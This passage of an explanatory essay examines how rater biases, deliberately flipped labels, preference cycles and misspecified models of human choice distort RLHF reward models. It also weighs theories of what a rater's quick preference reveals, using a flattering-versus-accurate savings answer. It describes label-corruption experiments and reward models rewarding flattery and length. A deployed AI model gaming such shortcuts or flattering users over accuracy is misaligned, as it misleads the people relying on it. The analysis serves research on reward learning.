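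They also show why a large workforce is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group are slightly correlated (0.1). Together the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the pull harder to measure, but not larger. Training, however, can magnify it. By the formula above, b = 0.12 raises the odds of the favored answer by 13% if λ is 1, but more than triples them if λ is 0.1.

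How much harm a pull does depends on its source. If raters favor whichever answer appears on the left, developers can randomize the sides. A then gains 0.12 in half of the comparisons and loses 0.12 in the rest, and a true share of 75% comes out as 74.9%. If raters favor longer answers, randomizing doesn't help, because an answer is the same length on either side. The reward model will give long answers extra credit. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that learn surface cues like this, which do predict the chosen answer in their training data. The wording of an item can also shift the judgments of everyone who reads it, as with the reactor requests that got different average harm ratings.

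Showing each pair in both orders lets developers measure the effect of order as well as cancel it. Suppose raters choose response A over response B 77% of the time when A comes first and 73% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.21 and 0.99. Half their sum, 1.10, is the gap between A and B with the order effect removed, and half their difference, 0.11, is the effect of coming first.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an AI judge. When the researchers repeated 493 requests exactly, the judge picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. When they reversed the order of the statements, it changed its answer in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study it favored the second-listed statement by about 3.6 percentage points, and in the second it had almost no overall lean. Exact repeats can't reveal a bias that acts the same way both times, so the consistency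 checks that catch careless raters would miss this order effect.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

Wu tested how random labeling errors affect two real reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to half of 160,800 training pairs. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. Flipping 16.3% of the training labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma.

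Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, changed much less. These are the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs with a different winner than under clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The flip formula explains why accuracy holds up, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. It predicts the margins less well. According to the formula, every gap shrinks to at most 1 − 2e of its original size, so the margin should halve by the time 25% of the labels are wrong, and sooner if the original gaps are large. DeBERTa fits this prediction, but Gemma kept half its margin with 32.6% of the labels wrong, where the formula allows at most 35%. The formula assumes that the model reproduces the click shares exactly, which a network trained on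 the data only once may not do. Wu also estimated the halving points from a curve through only five flip rates.

Accuracy also misses some changes in the model's predictions. With 10% of labels flipped, the predicted winner changed in 11% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and about 5% from wrong to right. The model was apparently close to guessing on these pairs, so the changes had little effect on overall accuracy.

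Random flips also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. As labels become less informative, a model may rely more on shortcuts such as length, so random errors can favor one kind of answer.

To see how this affects a language model's output, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models picked among them, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. Selection raised the grade by 0.335 with clean labels and by essentially nothing with 50% of labels flipped. The second result is expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. More worryingly, the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose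 from, so a developer watching those scores would think selection was working.

In the most damaging test, Wu inverted every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This changed DeBERTa's choice of winner in 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Inverting the 30% with the largest margins changed its choice in only 23%.

Ordinary uncertainty about close pairs may be less harmful. Raters who can't tell two answers apart will guess, which makes about half of their labels wrong, whereas Wu made all of them wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a more natural case, with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes most of its errors on close pairs but still picks the better answer more than half the time. Chance flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, slightly more than Wu inverted. The scaling trend being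 tested persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels only require more comparisons.

Wu injected all of the flipped labels, so they show what wrong labels would do but not how many raters produce. Wu's swap experiment doesn't measure this either, because raters saw the wrong answer only after they had clicked. The three-day retest gives a rough upper estimate. If raters had a firm preference in every pair and every mismatch came from random errors, repeating 68% of choices would imply an error rate of 20%, which lies between the two halving points. But some of those raters probably had only slight preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for people who sometimes pick the other answer.

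### When no single score fits

A reward model can also go wrong when every click is accurate. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers, in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each majority implies a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps add up to 2.08. No set of scores can fit all three, because the comparisons start and end at the same answer and the gaps would have to add up to zero.

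Three equal groups of raters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern, even though each person is consistent. A single rater could also produce it. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, such cycles arise when different features dominate different comparisons. A rater who constructs her preferences might notice rhythm when she compares A with B, humor when she compares B with C, and length when she compares C with A.

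Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the scores whose predicted shares come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If all three pairs in the example are equally common, A, B and C get the same score, and the model predicts a 50% share for every pair. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, A scores 0.59 higher than B, with C halfway between them. The developer's choice of how often to compare each pair therefore makes the model rank A above C, even though two-thirds of raters choose C over A.

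In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) describe the general case as a difference in scores plus a term specific to the pair. If that term is small, an ordinary reward model is a good first approximation. If it is large, they propose training on the pairwise preferences directly instead of fitting a single score. Dong and colleagues found that giving a reward model a more detailed description of each answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the detail helps the model tell answers apart but can also expose more cycles that no score can fit.

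### Separating values from biases

Even a perfect match to the clicks leaves open how much of a score reflects what raters value and how much reflects the way they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle this. They describe a person by two things, a reward function that represents her values and a "planner" that turns those values into actions, biases included. At least three such descriptions fit everything the goldfish rater does:

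- She values what she picks, and chooses well.
- She values the opposite, and always picks what she likes least.
- She values nothing in particular, and habit produces all her choices.

For any behavior and any set of values, some planner (a way of turning values into actions) would produce that behavior from those values. More observation doesn't help identify the person's values, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

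The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one produced by the shortest computer program. The three descriptions above need little more than a record of the behavior. A realistic description also has to spell out human biases, so they argue that it will be longer. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't rule out the opposite of the true values either. These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is the shortest.

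Nobody seriously thinks the rater picks the poem she hates, but we rule that out from what we know about people, not from the click data. Armstrong and Mindermann call background beliefs like this normative assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model includes the normative assumption that people usually choose what they value more.

The problem is more practical when the bias is small. A could get 53% of the clicks because it is better by 0.12 with no pull, equally good with a pull of 0.12, or worse by 0.5 with a pull of 0.62. Swapping the order of the answers separates the quality gap from the pull only because we assume that order has nothing to do with quality. We can't assume the same about length, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete.

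Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *From Observation to Intervention* for someone who learns by trying options that either succeed or fail. If an option works 40% of the time but the person mistakes a third of its failures for successes, she will act exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 60% of the time. An observer who sees only her actions can do no better than guess which of the two she is.

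Intervening can help an observer detect confirmation bias, where a person discounts bad results more when she already expects good ones. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what she believes. Raters compare texts and don't learn from repeated outcomes, so this result doesn't apply to them directly, but it supports varying the conditions of a choice as well as recording more choices.

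### How much a wrong model of the rater matters

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it matters how large an error this causes in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when a system infers a person's values from her actions, a tiny mismatch between the person and the model can lead to a huge error about those values. The proof relies on an invented person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

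But they also proved that if a person's choices respond smoothly to her values, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the mismatch. Roughly, this condition means that making chocolate more valuable to someone who already prefers it to vanilla will never make her switch to vanilla. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, but it held for many natural biases in their experiments. If it holds for raters, a slight pull should produce only a modest error, and better models of raters should improve the scores.

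The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with systems that assumed random errors. The wrong assumption made the inferred preferences far less accurate than the irrationality did. In one example, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one farther away, and a system that assumes random errors wrongly infers that she prefers the nearby one.

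*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a system that is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the system takes her choice as evidence for the opposite of what she values. Something similar could happen if a rater reads only the first half of an answer, but the reward model treats her choice as a judgment of the whole answer.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that people's preferences also depend on what they think the agent can do. For example, a rater might prefer a medical answer that sends the user to a doctor if she thinks the model is unreliable, and a direct diagnosis if she thinks it is an expert. Her values are the same in both cases, and she may have deliberated carefully, but labels she gave for a weak model could be misleading for a strong one.

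### Better models of rater error

Defenders of preference learning can reply that none of this requires giving up on comparisons, because developers can replace the simple noise in the Bradley-Terry model with something more realistic. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a "rationality" parameter β, which multiplies the score difference:

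P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

When β is near zero, the formula treats a click as almost random. If two answers have equal scores, a click with β at 0.2 changes those scores only a fifth as much as a click with β at 1. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected each comparison, and adjust β accordingly. They report that this produces a more rational model even when the training data are strongly biased.

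This is a sensible way to give suspect clicks less influence, but β can't represent a bias toward one answer. If two answers are equally good, the formula predicts 50% whatever β is, so fitting a share of 53% requires scoring one answer higher. Setting β to 0.5 for every comparison of the pair makes this error worse, doubling the gap in scores from 0.12 to 0.24. The method therefore needs enough unbiased comparisons of similar answers to outweigh the biased ones. The language model that looks for bias may also be biased.

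Developers can add a separate term for each known influence on raters' choices, such as order or length, but then they have to decide which influences count as bias. *Patterning in Practice* instead estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's results on a benchmark, then retrains the model with different weights on the pairs, but someone still has to choose which results to aim for. These methods can correct for influences that people agree are irrelevant. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why that agreement can't come from the raters' choices alone.

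Pairwise data may also contain too little information for a richer model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when raters have different tastes, finite pairwise data can't identify the mix of tastes. For example, 100 raters with no preferences among A, B and C would split about evenly on every pair. So would 100 raters if half firmly ranked them ABC and half CBA. A developer might want to build two versions of a model for the second group, but has no reason to do so for the first.

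Asking each rater to rank all three answers would distinguish the divided group from the indifferent one. B would come second every time in the divided group and about a third of the time in the indifferent group. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so their rankings contained this kind of information. Splitting the rankings into pairs discards it unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking.

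## What a quick comparison says about a person's values

A developer who could recover every rater's preferences exactly would still have to decide which ones to train on. If raters settle some comparisons with little conscious reasoning, experiments can measure how often those choices change on reflection. But whether a choice that changes was poor evidence of the person's values also depends on what we mean by values. There are at least four serious definitions, and they don't all lead to the same label.

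Imagine a rater who asks about her savings. She plans to put aside $200 in cash every month for ten years and expects to end up with $30,000. She compares two answers from a language model. According to the first, she is admirably disciplined and on course. According to the second, she will have $24,000 and would need to save $250 a month to reach $30,000. She immediately prefers the flattering answer. Then she multiplies $200 by 120 months, sees that the second answer is right, and prefers that one.

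### Taking the choice at face value

Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what they prefer, whatever process produced those choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize this tradition of "revealed preference" in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but they also explain its appeal. If a person's preferences follow certain rules of consistency (for example, she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C), a single number for each outcome, its utility, can represent them. The proofs of this don't depend on how long she thought or whether she could explain her preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF's use of preferences in place of values to this theory.

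There is also a moral case for counting quick choices as real preferences. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning without thinking still prefers that coffee. An observer who throws out her choice because she made it quickly replaces her judgment with his own. A company that trains AI systems may also have its own reasons for deciding which of her choices count.

On this view, the developer should train on what the rater clicked. An interface that records her first click will record the flattering answer, and one that waits until she has done the sum will record the accurate one. Both are choices, so the theory in its simplest form gives no reason to prefer either. If the developer records both, the two rows cancel out and the reward model gives the answers equal scores, though she never thought they were equally good.

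The main objection is that a choice depends on what a person believes as well as what she wants. Suppose the rater cares equally about warmth and accuracy, and scores each out of ten. She gives the flattering answer 8 for warmth and the other answer 4. Before checking, she gives both 8 for accuracy, so the flattering answer wins with an average of 8 to 6. After checking, she lowers its accuracy score to 2, and it loses by 5 to 6. She cared equally about warmth and accuracy both times, so her first choice came from a mistake about the sum rather than a wish to be misled.

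Defenders can reply that the theory already includes beliefs, because it assumes people maximize *expected* utility. They can treat the two clicks as one person's choices under different information and train on the better-informed one. This is a good reply, but it means a developer has to know what the rater believed when she clicked, as well as what she chose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a developer can't separate a person's values from her errors by observing her behavior alone.

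Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may help to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A developer could then give more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation. Suppose the developer sets the rationality parameter β from the previous section to 0.2 for the quick click and 1 for the considered one. The two clicks no longer cancel, and the best-fitting scores put the accurate answer about 2 points ahead. But under those scores, only 40% of quick clicks would go to the flattering answer, which is far too low if nearly every rater prefers it at first.

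### What people have learned but can't explain

Quick reactions may contain a lot of experience that people can't put into words. If so, asking for reasons could make their choices worse. The best-known evidence comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the students tasted five jams, then half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. On a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

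In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Their choices matched expert opinion less well if they had analyzed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course. According to Wilson and Schooler, people who look for reasons may base their choice on poor criteria, while those who rate every attribute tend toward moderate judgments, so the options start to look alike.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accept that disagreeing with an expert about jam does no harm, so they asked people how happy they were with their own choices. In their experiment, 43 women rated five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then chose one to take home. In the control group, 95% chose a painting, compared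 with 64% of those who had given reasons.

About 25 days later, the researchers phoned to ask whether the women had hung their posters, how much they liked them and how much money they would want for them. Those who had given reasons were roughly half a standard deviation less satisfied than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues think that the cat posters were easier to praise, and that the women's original tastes returned once they had lived with the posters for a while.

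In their data, even women who chose a painting were less satisfied if they had given reasons, by about a third of a standard deviation. Choosing the wrong kind of poster can't explain this gap, although with only 14 and 19 women in the two groups it could be chance.

The jam result is also open to doubt because most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been describing faded memories. According to the MIT Press Reader, five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five students are too few to show whether the delay explains the result.

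The bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking has often failed to replicate. In one early study, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction, and *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) reports further failures to replicate it. These failures concern choices people haven't made yet, so they don't show that listing reasons is harmless when someone already has a preference.

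Cushman offers a different defense of quick reactions, in which even made-up reasons can be useful. One of his examples is a custom in Fiji that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but most mothers avoid them simply because it is the custom. A mother who wonders why she avoids them might conclude that they are dangerous. That isn't why she avoided them, but it is true, and it gives her a reason to keep them away from her baby as well. Cushman describes this as an inference by Bayes' rule:

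P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

A person asks which desires and beliefs would have made her own action sensible, and favors those that were already plausible. Inverse reinforcement learning is a similar procedure in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behavior.

The rater can apply the rule to her own first click. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that she values encouragement from a chatbot. She would click on the flattering answer 90% of the time if she did and 50% of the time if she didn't. After clicking on it, she should be 64% sure that she does. But then she does the sum and realizes that she had taken the praise to mean her figures were right. If that mistake would have led her to click on the answer 90% of the time whether or not she values encouragement, the click is no evidence that she does, and she should go back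 to 50%. Cushman expects people to discount errors like this, just as someone who jumps away from a rubber snake doesn't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

Anyone who always trusts quick reactions would train on the flattering answer about the savings plan. That would be reasonable if both answers had the right total and differed only in tone, because the rater has probably learned from years of talking to people what real encouragement sounds like. It is much less reasonable here because she learned that one of the answers was wrong, while Wilson and Schooler's students learned nothing new about the jams by examining their feelings about them.

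The deeper objection is that experience may have trained us to want things we don't value. Cushman calls a desire "useful" if it promotes biological fitness, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. Defenders can reply that they don't need fitness as the standard, because they can ask people later whether they are happy with their choices, as the poster study did.

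Altay and Mercier, in a commentary on Cushman's article, also doubt that made-up reasons improve decisions. They think people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. In one study they cite, asking people to justify their decisions made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, matching what each culture approves of. Cushman accepts that reputation explains part of why people rationalize, and thinks his own account explains another part. Reputation may be the more important part for a developer, since a paid rater writes her reasons for someone who can stop hiring her.

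### What she would endorse on reflection

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. Because that correction depends on how people reason, and on their emotions and biases, they argue that AI safety needs experiments on people as well as on machines.

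Philosophers call one method for this kind of correction reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles, and makes the smallest changes to either needed to make them agree. The rater might start with the principle that a chatbot should never flatter anyone. Then she imagines a nervous child showing the chatbot his first poem, and finds that she wants the chatbot to be generous. She could decide that generosity is wrong even in that case, or narrow her principle to cover only facts that someone will act on. The narrower principle would still rule out the flattering answer about her savings.

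On this view, the developer should train on the accurate answer, because the rater now rejects the belief that made the flattering answer attractive. Her first reaction still matters as a starting point, and if she still wanted warmth after doing the sum, that preference would count.

Critics can say that reflection isn't a single process. Different instructions to think have moved people's moral judgments in different directions, and the women who wrote about their posters were reflecting too, yet they ended up less happy. But defenders of reflective endorsement don't have to claim that thinking always improves a judgment. The women's reports weeks later of how they felt about their posters were also considered judgments, and better informed because the women had lived with the posters. The poster study is therefore evidence against a hurried list of reasons, not against reflective endorsement.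 The rater's correction to the savings sum should hold up much better than such a list, since the rater is unlikely to go back to believing that 200 times 120 is 30,000.

People whose values really change are harder to deal with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a system could aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. This works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But values can also drift, and people can change them deliberately or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases the later preference isn't better informed than the earlier one. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for a year might come to want praise more than accuracy and sincerely endorse that preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that raters' labels record preferences at one point in time, while the people who use the system keep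 changing.

Defenders can limit their claim to corrections of fact. The narrower claim covers the savings plan, but they still have no answer about the person who has learned to love praise.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They observe that raters in RLHF are instructed to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so a rater's choice is usually a judgment that one answer is better *of its kind*, rather than a report of what the rater would want as a user. Similarly, a driving examiner judges whether a learner drove safely, which has little to do with whether the examiner enjoyed the ride. On this account, a machine can learn a standard from comparisons, and it should aim to meet that standard rather than to satisfy the rater.

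"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper starts from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. If two options are so different that neither is clearly better, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer. It also recognizes that the person's values can matter more than their immediate request, and it may refuse to help them harm others.

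A developer who follows this approach would train on the accurate answer, because people who ask an assistant about their savings need the right total. Reflective endorsement leads to the same choice here. But suppose the rater works out that she will be $6,000 short and still prefers the flattering answer because it keeps her motivated. The developer should then train on the flattering answer if only her informed preference matters, but still on the accurate one if the role requires truthfulness.

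Norms can conflict here, since a good assistant should also respect her decision about what she wants to hear. An answer could satisfy both norms by praising her discipline and giving her the right total, but neither answer in the pair does both.

Critics ask who gets to set the norms. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that AI shouldn't simply match preferences, but objects that people with harmful values could negotiate norms that endorse those values. It argues for a minimum standard that nobody can negotiate away.

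Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer part of this objection, because they don't propose settling norms by majority vote. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might still have a veto. For judgments of harm, they suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected. They accept that they can't say exactly what an assistant's norms should be, and think society will have to decide. A minimum standard has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what it includes.

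Asking raters which answer is more truthful, instead of which they prefer, doesn't improve the labels. A hurried rater may still choose the flattering answer. But if the question is about arithmetic, the developer can use a calculator to correct her mistake without claiming to know her values better than she does.

### Where evidence could decide

The four approaches differ over two versions of the savings example:

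| What should decide the label | She prefers the accurate answer after checking | She still prefers the flattering answer after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice, however she made it | Whichever click the developer recorded | Flattering |
| Her quick reaction | Flattering | Flattering |
| What she endorses on informed reflection | Accurate | Flattering |
| The norms of an assistant's role | Accurate | Accurate, if truthfulness comes first |

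Some of the disagreement in the middle column is about facts. If quick reactions draw on useful experience, raters who click at once should be happier with their choices later than raters who stop to analyze them. A developer could test this by randomly assigning people to click at once, to write reasons first or to check each answer's claims first, and then asking a month later which answer they would rather have had. Quick clicks might do better on tone and checked ones on facts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also testing whether a stated preference predicts what people do. If the rater clicked on the flattering answer but then raised her savings to $250 a month, that would suggest she took the other answer seriously.

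The effect of giving reasons may also depend on how much raters know. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. If the same is true of raters, asking experts for reasons would be less risky than asking novices.

Experiments could also show whether reflection leads to a definite answer. If raters who follow different instructions for reflecting mostly reach the same preference, it makes sense to talk about what they would endorse on reflection. If they don't, the developer's choice of instructions partly determines the answer. Even people who accept any choice as evidence of values need to know, if they allow for mistakes, whether quick errors are random or mostly favor praise.

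The rater in the right-hand column, by contrast, knows the total, has thought about it and still wants the praise. More data on her choices could show how firmly she wants it, but not whether an assistant ought to give it to her. Data also could not establish who should have a say in an assistant's norms, or whether a person's present values should outweigh the ones she will have in ten years.

Later satisfaction can't settle these questions either, because using it as the test assumes that satisfaction is what counts. A rater who believed the flattering answer about her savings might well be happier a month later than one who believed the accurate answer. The first rater might not find out about the missing $6,000 until the ten years were up.
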